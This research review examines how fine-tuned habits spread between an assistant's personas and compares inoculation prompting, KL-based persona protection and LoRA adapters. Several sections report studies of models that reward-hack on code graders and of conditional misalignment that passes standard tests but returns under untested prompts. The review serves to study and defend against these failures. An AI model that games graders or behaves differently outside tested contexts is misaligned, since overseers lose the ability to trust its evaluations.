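Zhao and colleagues' main correlation could also arise if a habit simply spreads to the prompts most like the training prompt. If the default is more typical than most prompts, training near it will affect more of them. To test this against a hierarchy, one could take two personas that are close to each other but far from the default, train one, and measure the habit in the other and in the default. If personas form a hierarchy, the habit should spread little to either, but if only resemblance matters, it should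 spread a lot to the other persona. Zhao and colleagues' full grid of training and test prompts may contain suitable pairs, but they report only each prompt's distance from the default.

Distance also leaves out how strongly a model learns a habit and where in the network it learns it. Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied spread between subjects, found that the rate of a trait in the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, largely predicted its rate in another, $p_{\text{out}}$:

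$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches rates near 0 and 100%, much as log-odds do. For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to one line. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, $\beta$ was smaller for unsafe advice, so less of it spread at the same strength. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. If the same holds between prompts, two habits trained under one preset could spread very differently, as they did under Playful Mentor.

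### Whether it accounts for Nerdy

ChatGPT's Nerdy persona looks like a counterexample. Its prompt is distinctive, so the habit of mentioning goblins should have stayed confined to that persona, but in ChatGPT it spread beyond it. The habit did stay confined in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the opening sentence of the same prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9 points.

The two results are closer than they look because narrowness is a difference in percentage points. An average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response elsewhere in ChatGPT. If 10% of Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins, about 0.13% of other responses would have, and narrowness would have been 9.9 points out of a possible 10. By this measure, goblin mentions were almost entirely confined to Nerdy. People still noticed goblins outside Nerdy because 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses came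 from there, so even a tiny rate produced many mentions.

The view doesn't explain the growth in goblin mentions. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which in the toy model happens when nearly all of the change is shared. Zhao and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the same thing happened in their models. After those models were trained under distant prompts, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers elsewhere. That could be a large multiple of the starting rate, but 1,000 test questions were too few to measure a starting rate of one in ten thousand.

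The way they made their goblin data also made a local result more likely under Playful Mentor. They generated the answers with that prompt and an instruction to mention goblins, then used the same answers with every training prompt. The answers already matched Playful Mentor's voice, so under that prompt the model only had to learn to mention goblins. Under "You are a helpful assistant" it had to learn the voice as well. This can't be the whole explanation, since goblins were just as local on average across the three prompts in the two-stage experiment, and only one of the 15 prompts was Nerdy's.

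OpenAI's training differed in ways that could have made the habit spread more. OpenAI used RL, whereas all 120 models learned from example answers. When Zhao and colleagues used RL to train a model under a "Programmer" prompt, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 50.0% under three other prompts, so narrowness was about zero. They don't report how far the "Programmer" prompt is from the default, and the distance may be small.

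Training history offers a more interesting explanation. ChatGPT's default persona already mentioned goblins occasionally, and some Nerdy answers may have entered its SFT data between one model and the next. That would recreate the two-stage experiment, in which later training under a distant prompt spreads because the habit was first trained into the default. If so, more of the Nerdy training should have spread to the default in each new model than in the last. OpenAI could check by comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 on how much the log-odds of mentioning a goblin rose under the default for each unit they rose under Nerdy.

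OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls and pigeons alongside the goblins in GPT-5.5's data, as we would expect if Nerdy training had made the default character more whimsical and not just more likely to use one word. But the Nerdy reward may have favoured those creatures directly. A better test would measure a whimsical habit that the reward never favoured, in the default persona before and after Nerdy training.

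## The view that context can keep personas apart

OpenAI's reward for nerdiness did nothing to discourage mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy prompt. On this view, the problem is that omission rather than the shared weights, and one network can keep its personas apart if training teaches it which behaviour fits which context.

Networks can learn such distinctions from small cues. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, with a special marker in the requests for insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers otherwise.

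The secure half of that data is important for keeping the personas apart. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on risky financial advice, always after the system prompt "The session number is 849172." On general questions, the model then gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time under that prompt, but also 48.8% of the time under others. When they penalized changes to the default persona during the same training, the rates were 68.8% under that prompt and 3.3% under others. The network could therefore confine the behaviour to one prompt, but training on examples under that prompt alone didn't produce this result.

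### Inoculation prompting

Training data often teaches an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. Inoculation prompting deals with this by requesting the unwanted trait during training. In Tan and colleagues' simplest example, the data consisted of short maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the aim was to keep the Spanish but lose the capitals. They put the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses." in front of every training example. After fine-tuning, they removed the prompt and asked the model ordinary chat questions. GPT-4.1 still answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals. When trained without the prompt, it learned both habits.

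Tan and colleagues argue that requesting capitals in the training prompt helps get rid of them because the prompt makes them unsurprising. The model already writes in capitals when prompted to, so training has little left to correct and puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves everywhere.

The toy model of a verbal tic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the default persona mentions goblins in 0.1% of answers, half of every change goes through the shared term, and training continues until 99% of answers under the training prompt mention goblins.

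| Training prompt | Rate under it at the start | Rise in its log-odds | Default rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about goblins | 0.1% | 11.5 | 24% |
| Requests goblins | 90% | 2.4 | 0.33% |

Both models end up mentioning goblins equally often under their training prompts. The second model needed a much smaller change to reach that rate, so much less of the habit spread to its default persona.

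If this explanation is right, only a prompt that brings out the trait should work, and Tan and colleagues found roughly that. In models trained to write insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." prevented most emergent misalignment. So did a prompt describing code with subtle errors, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. Prompts that mentioned malice also worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

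Two other experiments by Tan and colleagues are closer to a menu of presets. In one, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish answers came with a prompt requesting that language. Without the prompt, the model reliably answered in French. In the other, they taught a Qwen model to write in capitals under "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." They then trained it further on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of the two names as the inoculation prompt. Bob's name suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. Alice's name had a weaker effect on the capitals.

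A preset's prompt may therefore inoculate the other personas against the traits it already brings out. Nerdy's prompt requested playfulness but not goblins, so it would have done more to contain the playfulness than the goblins. To inoculate against the goblins, OpenAI would have had to notice them and add them to the prompt. Inoculation also needs a model that can produce the trait on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked badly for hate speech, which the model refused to write, and for a cipher it hadn't yet learned.

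### How suppressed traits return

Inoculation makes a trait rarer without removing it. When Tan and colleagues gave their inoculated models new system prompts, the trait often came back, sometimes under prompts that seemed to discourage it. For example, the prompt "You write secure code" brought out emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) named this pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. A conditionally misaligned model behaves well in standard tests but badly when the input resembles its training data. After inoculation, the training prompt triggered the bad behavior, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, even those with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when models learned from answers they had written themselves, or from examples that included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

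Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested which prompts bring a trait back. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant.", and tested them under 18 system prompts. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time under the training prompt. Part of that rise may be obedience, since the training prompt is in effect an instruction to be malicious. But the rate also rose under a prompt about liking to give unusual tips, which contains no harmful instruction.

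To predict the strength of each prompt $t$, Kwon and colleagues recorded the network's hidden state $h(q,t)$, its internal signals just before it answers a question $q$. They compared this with the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples, $\mu_{\text{train}}$:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu_{\text{train}}\big).$$

In the 7B models, the prompts' ranking by this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by misalignment. When a separate text model measured similarity of wording instead, the correlation was 0.67. In the 14B models, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

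The gap was wider for capital letters. Correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden states, and −0.24 and −0.19 for wording. The prompts in that test included a royal herald, a town crier and "Do not write in uppercase." Wording probably did so badly because the text of a ban on capitals looks much like the text of a request for them.

A company could run this check on its presets before releasing a model, and test most heavily those whose hidden states are closest to the training prompt's. The check might work less well on these presets, because Kwon and colleagues chose prompts ranging from a malicious assistant to a harmless one, and seven presets that are all fairly helpful are harder to rank. Their result is also only a correlation, so making two prompts' hidden states less alike might not stop the leak.

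If personas interfere because ordinary prompts resemble one another, a company could mark each persona with something unlike any ordinary prompt. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a newly invented token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents describing a special mode, marked by the new token, in which AI systems may behave unsafely. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, using prompts that placed it in that mode. When the token was absent, misaligned answers on subjects outside the training fell from 41% to 17%.

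Prompts similar to those in the harmful training still brought misalignment back without the token. Training a behaviour with a token doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will appear only with that token, because the model can also learn to respond to the surrounding words. The method also did not work reliably in related models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better with far fewer resources.

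### Whether removing the prompt explains the success

Inoculated models are trained with one prompt and tested with another, which confounds the reported successes. If a model ties everything it learns to the exact training prompt, whatever that prompt says, removing the prompt weakens every trait, and the drop in the unwanted trait looks like inoculation. Riché and colleagues list this among the method's known drawbacks, along with the loss of wanted traits.

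Inoculation can also weaken a wanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on answers that stated how confident the model was, a trait they wanted, but were written in a poetic style they didn't want. On a scale from 0 to 100, inoculation cut the score for poetic style from 67.4 to 16.4, but also cut the score for stating confidence from 83.4 to 67.9.

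The confound can't be the full explanation, because irrelevant prompts would then work as well as relevant ones. Tan and colleagues put a meaningless marker in front of the insecure code, but the marker did not prevent emergent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the same prompts about a special mode but without the documents explaining that mode, and misalignment did not fall. Both experiments used harmful data, however, and a fixed prompt may matter more for other traits. A test of inoculation should include a copy of the model trained under an irrelevant prompt and report how much of the wanted trait survived.

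For presets, it doesn't much matter whether inoculation or mere dependence on the prompt confines Quirky's manner to Quirky's prompt, because the company wants the manner to depend on that prompt. The difference does matter if the same data teaches something that every preset should learn.

### Leaving some examples without the prompt

Dymkiewicz and colleagues' remedy is stratified inoculation, which leaves some examples uninoculated. It needs a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main tests, clean examples made up 5% of the available data, and the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training run. They paired these examples with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait, including neutral prompts, unrelated facts and outright bans on it. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

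In the test closest to Tan and colleagues' example, the wanted trait was French and the unwanted one was capitals. Under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", stratified inoculation raised the score for French from 52.9 to 71.2 and lowered the score for capitals from 11.5 to 4.7, its level before training. The next table shows the average score for the unwanted trait, again from 0 to 100, over six kinds of prompt that didn't request it. The last column shows a model trained on a full-sized set of clean examples.

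| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Inoculation | Stratified | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Self-introduction | Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

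The capitals score under ordinary inoculation, 31.1, is almost three times the 11.5 found under the usual test prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed most of the leak. Stratified inoculation leaked less in all six cases. Some of its remaining scores barely count as leaks, because the model already scored 27.8 for flattery under the usual test prompt before any training. Stratified inoculation did fail on financial advice, with a score of 28.6 compared with 3.9 for clean data.

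Discarding the bad examples and training once on the clean 5% produced, on average over the six cases, just over half as much of the wanted trait as training on the full clean set. Stratified inoculation produced 97% as much. The small set alone was nearly enough for French, where it gave a score of 63.8 and leaked only 2.7 points of capitals. Repeating the small set for longer closed most of the average gap, but it damaged the model that gave financial advice, and nearly half of that model's answers were too garbled to score.

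When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, the leak grew substantially, but putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt had little effect. A company makes the first, more harmful mistake if it stores a Nerdy answer with the default prompt attached. If it is unsure about an answer, leaving the Nerdy prompt attached is safer.

Stratified inoculation confines a trait rather than erasing it. The French model still scored 90.6 for capitals under the inoculation prompt, but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. Keeping the trait under one prompt would be a flaw if the trait were dangerous, but it is close to what a preset needs.

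### Persona-preserving regularization

Zhao and colleagues' penalty for changes to the default persona doesn't require anyone to identify the unwanted trait. They call the method persona-preserving regularization. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training, $c_k$ the prompt of the persona in training and $c_{\text{ref}}$ the prompt of the persona to protect, called the reference. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_k(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c_{\text{ref}})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big].$$

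The added term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability under $c_{\text{ref}}$, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. It does not directly limit what the model does under $c_k$.

A company can get much the same effect with ordinary SFT. Written out, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, c_{\text{ref}}) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

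and the first logarithm doesn't depend on $\theta$. Minimizing the rest means making the original model's answers likely, which is the SFT loss on those answers. In the replay version, the trainers therefore sample answers from the original model under the reference prompt and mix them into the training data.

Zhao and colleagues protected the default persona and trained the habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", from which habits spread most easily. Each cell gives the rate under that prompt, then the average under other prompts, both as percentages.

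| Model and habit | No protection | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 62.7 / 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating on code | 69.0 / 69.5 | 85.1 / 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on code | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

The direct penalty gave similar results. These effects are strong, given that the training prompt and the protected prompt differed only by a bland sentence that many products use. The habit also remained at least as common under its own prompt in three of the four rows, and almost as common in the fourth. Cheating was harder to contain, and Llama still cheated in a quarter of its answers under other prompts.

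The average covers about 18 prompts, including the protected default, which makes the method look slightly better. Even if the default's goblin rate was zero, leaving it out would raise Qwen's figure only from 4.0% to about 4.2%. A bigger worry is that an average can hide one bad prompt. A rate of 4.0% over 18 prompts could mean 72% under one prompt and zero under the rest, so a company with seven options needs a separate figure for each.

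Zhao and colleagues argue that protecting the default persona protects the others because they build on it. But the contrasting examples might simply teach the model that the prompt matters, in which case a different reference persona would work nearly as well. Training with a distant persona as the reference would help separate these explanations, but they report results only for the default.

### Confining a habit and suppressing it

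For RL, Zhao and colleagues reverse the divergence, averaging over the current model's answers instead of the original's. This penalizes new habits more heavily. If the original model mentions goblins in 0.1% of answers and the current model in 20%, and nothing else has changed, the forward divergence is about 0.22 and the reverse is about 0.88.

They again used the coding problems with a faulty grader, training Qwen3-4B under the "Programmer" prompt and protecting the default. The table gives the lowest and highest rates, in per cent, across the Programmer prompt, the default, a generic assistant prompt and a prompt that forbids cheating.

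| Training | Cheating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.3–43.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 41.8–54.7 | 43.3–45.4 |
| RL with a penalty under the training prompt | 0 | 38.9–42.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1 | 37.8–40.0 |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2 | 42.7–45.1 |

Persona-preserving regularization looks by far the best, although the gains in accuracy are again no larger than the variation between runs. Inoculation did poorly here. Riché and colleagues cite a more favourable result from MacDiarmid and co-authors, in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in a company's own RL training. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the cheating itself and the second concerns the wider misalignment that can follow from it.

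The cheating also vanished under the Programmer prompt, even though the added penalty doesn't forbid it there. So in RL the method suppressed cheating instead of confining it. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that RL can reinforce only what the model tries, and the penalty makes cheating rarer under every prompt, so the model hardly ever discovers it. In SFT the examples demonstrate cheating, so the model can learn it without trying it first.

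This leaves some doubt about how the method would have affected Nerdy, which OpenAI trained by RL. A playful manner would probably have survived, because the prompt alone produced plenty of playful answers to reward. A rare quirk such as the goblins might have disappeared from Nerdy as well as from the default. OpenAI would have been happy with that, but if a company wanted RL to give one preset a new trait, the trait might never develop.

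### Protecting a whole menu

To protect several personas at once, a company can add one penalty for each:

$$L(\theta) = L_k(\theta) + \sum_{r \in R} \lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c_r)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c_r)\big)\Big].$$

$R$ is the set of reference personas, and $\lambda_r$ is the weight on persona $r$. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a menu of presets, so what follows is partly guesswork.

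The default should get protection first, since it has the most users and protecting it also protected other prompts. The presets most like the one in training should come next, because *Story Imprinting* found that habits spread between similar characters. For example, when Quirky is in training, Friendly probably needs protection more than Efficient does. Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure, or the distances Zhao and colleagues used to forecast spread, could help in choosing which presets to protect.

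Suppose Quirky has 10,000 training examples and the company replays another 10,000 for each persona it protects. Protecting the default alone doubles the amount of training, and protecting all six other options multiplies it by seven. The company only has to generate the replayed answers once per model and can reuse them for every preset. If it trains all the presets together by SFT, each preset's own examples already protect it, as long as they are free of the other presets' habits. A later stage of RL on one preset includes no examples of the others unless the company adds them.

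The penalty can also reduce performance if it is too strong. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. A KL penalty with a weight of 5 reduced this to 3.6%, but accuracy on the task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that even a weight of 0.01 removed nearly all the cheating in their RL runs, and that larger weights mainly lowered accuracy.

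The effect of the penalty probably depends on where it is applied. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a penalty under the training prompt worked against the improvement the training was meant to produce, while a penalty under the default prompt did not. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a KL penalty on general chat left a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts essentially unchanged while the model learned to answer questions about its own decisions. Riché and colleagues ranked a KL penalty on neutral data last overall across nine tests, but those tests rewarded methods that let a wanted trait spread while holding back an unwanted one, and such a penalty tends to hold back both. This is a drawback for skills, but not for a manner of speaking that belongs to one preset, since that shouldn't spread at all.

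Replay also preserves the original model's faults, including any goblins in its stored answers. Whenever the company deliberately changes the default, it has to generate new reference answers, or replaying the old ones will train the model back toward the old default.

### Prompts nobody tested

Mixing in good examples can hide a behaviour from tests instead of confining it to the intended prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

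GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When instructed in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, the same model gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, and a model trained with only 20% insecure code did so 22.3% of the time. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove this weakness.

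In both cases the model seems to have learned to rely on whatever distinguished the bad examples from the good ones, such as fish or the look of code. The same could happen with a preset. If Nerdy's examples are mostly about science and the replayed default answers are mostly about cooking, the model may learn to mention goblins whenever the subject is science. Using the same questions under every preset would remove that cue and leave the prompt as the main difference. Varying the prompts on the clean examples, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues did, should also help.

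No company can test every context, because users also set a tone through what they write. OpenAI could use automated tests to cover ChatGPT's seven styles and four settings with three options each, which give $7 \times 3^4 = 567$ combinations. But Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to contexts that build up over a conversation.

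## The view that personas need separate parameters: adapters

A model that tells its personas apart by their prompts may still confuse them under a prompt that nobody tested. Separate parameters avoid this problem. If training for Quirky changes only weights that Professional never uses, it can't change Professional under any prompt. A company could get this separation by keeping a complete copy of the model for each persona, but it would have to store and run seven large models. Adapters give much the same separation with a small fraction of the weights.

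### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix, $W_0$, and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x.$$

Here $x$ is the list that enters the layer, $h$ is the list that leaves it, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. If the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and reduces $x$ to 16 numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and turns those 16 numbers into 4,096 outputs. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect until the first update.

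The full matrix has $4{,}096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216$ weights. The adapter has $2 \times 16 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$, about 0.8% as many, and seven such adapters together have about 5.5%.

### One adapter per persona

Write $\theta_0$ for the frozen base and $\phi_k$ for the adapter of persona $k$. That persona's answers depend on these two sets of weights alone, so

$$\nabla_{\phi_j} L_k(\theta_0, \phi_k) = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq k.$$

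A training step for Nerdy therefore changes only Nerdy's adapter. The default persona runs without that adapter, so it gives every answer exactly the same probability as before. This result is exact and holds for thousands of steps with any optimiser, whereas when personas share weights, an inner product of zero rules out an effect only approximately, and only for one small step. In the toy model of a verbal tic, separate adapters are the case where none of the change goes through the shared term.

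In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for four assistant personas (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) on a frozen Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. During training, the model with the adapter wrote answers without a persona description in the prompt. The frozen base model received the description and a critique of each answer, and the adapter learned to match the base model's probabilities. The finished adapter needs no persona prompt, so the persona depends on which adapter the system loads rather than on how the network processes an instruction.

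If OpenAI had trained the Nerdy persona as an adapter, the reward for nerdiness could not have directly made default answers mention goblins more often.

### What the personas still share

The reuse of stored answers is one such route, since any adapter trained on a Nerdy answer can learn to mention goblins. A shared reward model is another. If one reward model scores all seven presets and gives slightly higher scores to answers that mention goblins, each adapter would learn the habit separately. The result would look like spillover, although no persona had affected another. But if the company later refits the reward model to users' ratings of Quirky, Quirky would cause changes in every preset trained against that model.

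Every adapter also builds on the base. If the default persona has no adapter, a company that wants to retrain the default has to change the base, which affects all the presets. Giving the default its own adapter avoids this until the company replaces the base with a newer model. The new base computes different internal signals, so the old adapters may no longer produce the same personas. Nakatsu and Wang (2026) ran into a mild form of this problem in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*. They trained two character adapters on one compressed version of a Gemma model and ran them on another. They disclose the mismatch, which could have altered the characters' voices but not the logic they were mainly testing.

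Personas can also affect one another through the text of a conversation. Nakatsu and Wang's system uses one adapter to work out advice and another to voice it in character. For comparison, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model do both jobs in a single pass. A long, misleading chat history in the character's voice cut its score for correct advice from 0.669 to 0.150, mostly because the model stopped producing the required format. A separate pass that worked out the advice from a prompt without the history produced the same output however long the history grew.

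The separate adapter was not enough on its own. When Nakatsu and Wang also put the history into the advice prompt, the Llama model still did better than the single pass, but the performance of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model collapsed. These losses come from the prompt, not from training, but a user who switches presets mid-conversation could have the same trouble, because everything generated under the old preset stays in the new one's context.

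A system can also load the wrong adapter. Nakatsu and Wang tested this by using a character's adapter to work out the advice. Over 30 runs with short, clean prompts, the average score was 0.524, compared with 0.583 with the right adapter, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the 30 outputs lacked the required format, compared with none with the right adapter. Each adapter was trained on only 20 examples, so the same mistake with a thoroughly trained persona could do more damage.

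### Adapter systems for characters and traits

Researchers have built several adapter systems for role-play, mostly to make the characters convincing. *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an early one, divided the two LoRA matrices into blocks that don't overlap, trained each block only on one character's dialogues, and used a learned gate to choose the block. The base model was Llama 2 7B. The table compares Neeko with a single adapter for all the characters and with a separate, fully trained model for each. The score averages seven measures, including behaviour, manner of speaking and knowledge, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

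| System | Average score | Memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each character | 5.62 | 107.84 GB | 48.55 hours |
| One adapter for all characters | 5.54 | 13.49 GB | 1.72 hours |
| Neeko, with one block for each character | 5.61 | 13.55 GB | 2.01 hours |

Neeko nearly matched the separate models with an eighth of the memory. But the single shared adapter was only 0.07 behind, so training the characters together did little harm, if any. The shared adapter scored slightly higher on behaviour (6.23 against 6.12) and manner of speaking (5.00 against 4.96), the measures most relevant to a preset's purpose. Neeko's advantage came mainly from knowledge and staying in character.

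These scores measure how well a model plays its characters. To measure interference, one would score a character, train another, and then score the first again. Yu, Luo and colleagues came close to this test when they trained eight characters and then added a ninth. The ninth scored 5.62 with a new block and 5.48 when they continued training the shared adapter instead. They suggest that the shared adapter had forgotten its earlier characters, but both scores are for the ninth character, so they don't show whether the model got worse at the other eight.

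In another test, the model switched characters in each round of a conversation, and the judge looked for traces of the previous character. Neeko scored 5.87, the shared adapter 5.83 and a prompted Llama chat model 5.67. This is the closest the evaluation comes to measuring spillover, but a trace of the previous character could come from the conversation text as easily as from shared weights.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, used adapters to control how strongly a model shows a personality trait. They trained Qwen3-14B on one Myers-Briggs pole at a time, such as Feeling, and saved the adapter after every update. They used a questionnaire to score each saved adapter from 0 to 100. They kept ten adapters with steady scores, then used RL to train a small network that mixes them to reach a requested strength.

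The mixes missed the requested strength by an average of 6.79 points. Choosing the single saved adapter with the closest score missed by 10.18 points, and scaling a fixed "personality vector" missed by 11.36. The best prompting method, which used GPT-5 mini, missed by 14.97. Part of Fusian's lead may exist because Chen and Pan trained the mixing network on the same questionnaire they used for the final evaluation. The questionnaire also measures how the model describes itself, not how it behaves.

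Fusian controls one dimension at a time, and Chen and Pan leave combinations to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether turning up Feeling also changes Extraversion, which is interference a company would care about.

Some systems generate an adapter for each character instead of training each one directly. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) mentions HyCoRA, which produces a character's adapter from a list of numbers that represents the character. The adapters are separate, but the characters still share the weights of the one network that generates them. Training that network on one character can therefore change the adapters it produces for the others.

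### A small adapter can still teach a broad habit

A separate adapter keeps a habit out of other personas, but the habit can still spread to new topics within its own persona, even if the adapter has few weights. Suppose the Nerdy adapter learns to mention goblins from answers about science. Separate weights keep this habit out of the Professional persona, but the Nerdy persona may still mention goblins when a user asks for advice about a funeral.

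Mukherjee and colleagues measured this kind of spread by the slope $\beta$ of a line fitted to a trait's rates in two subjects. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for unsafe advice under LoRA and under full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Varying the LoRA rank also made little difference. So LoRA did not keep unsafe advice within its subject much better than full fine-tuning did.

The choice of which layers to train made more difference. With unsafe medical advice as the training data and home repairs as the other subject, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If the trait starts in 50% of medical answers and 10% of repair answers, and further training raises the medical rate to 90%, the repair rate rises to about 32% with a slope of 0.63 and 21% with a slope of 0.37. Lowering the steeper slope by 0.13 would reduce the 32% only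 to about 26%.

Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why. Adding a direction for unsafe advice to the network's activations worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so the layers where a trait is easiest to bring out don't explain the pattern.

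Flattery is a closer comparison for presets than unsafe advice because it is a manner of speaking, and it spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. If a verbal tic behaves like flattery, confining an adapter to the last layers would do little to contain it. If the method did work on manners, it could cause a new problem, because a company wants its Quirky preset to be quirky about every subject.

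A small adapter can spread a trait more than full fine-tuning does. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and then asked it general questions. After training with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, 3.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Each figure pools four training runs, and in one LoRA run the model was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code.

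In a separate set of runs, one per rank, the rate fell as the adapter grew: 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses a malicious character already in the model. Rank may not be the only cause, because the larger adapters also fitted the training data better. The pattern was absent in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the rate stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

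The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depended on the data. After training on bad medical advice, the large model gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found little difference between the methods when they trained on openly harmful advice of the same kind.

Steering the model away from the malicious character during training does not reliably prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the network's signals that corresponds to this character and pushed the model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on the medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%.

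### Adapters that share a part

Complete separation means that no persona benefits from another's training. A common compromise is to give each persona its own adapter and add one that all of them use and train:

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{common}} + \Delta W_k.$$

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to teach a language model about the movements of simulated robots. Each of the six training objectives had its own adapter, and all six also updated a shared adapter. The finished controller succeeded 69.8% of the time on 30 robot tasks, compared with 63.1% without the shared adapter. The shared adapter was also the starting point for the controller, so the gain may not come entirely from sharing between the objectives.

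When this design is used for personas, the toy model of a verbal tic applies again, with the common adapter as the shared term. If the common adapter and Nerdy's own adapter are equally sensitive, about half of what Nerdy learns goes into the common adapter and so reaches the default. A company could limit this by first training the common adapter on manners it wants in every preset, then freezing it before training any preset.

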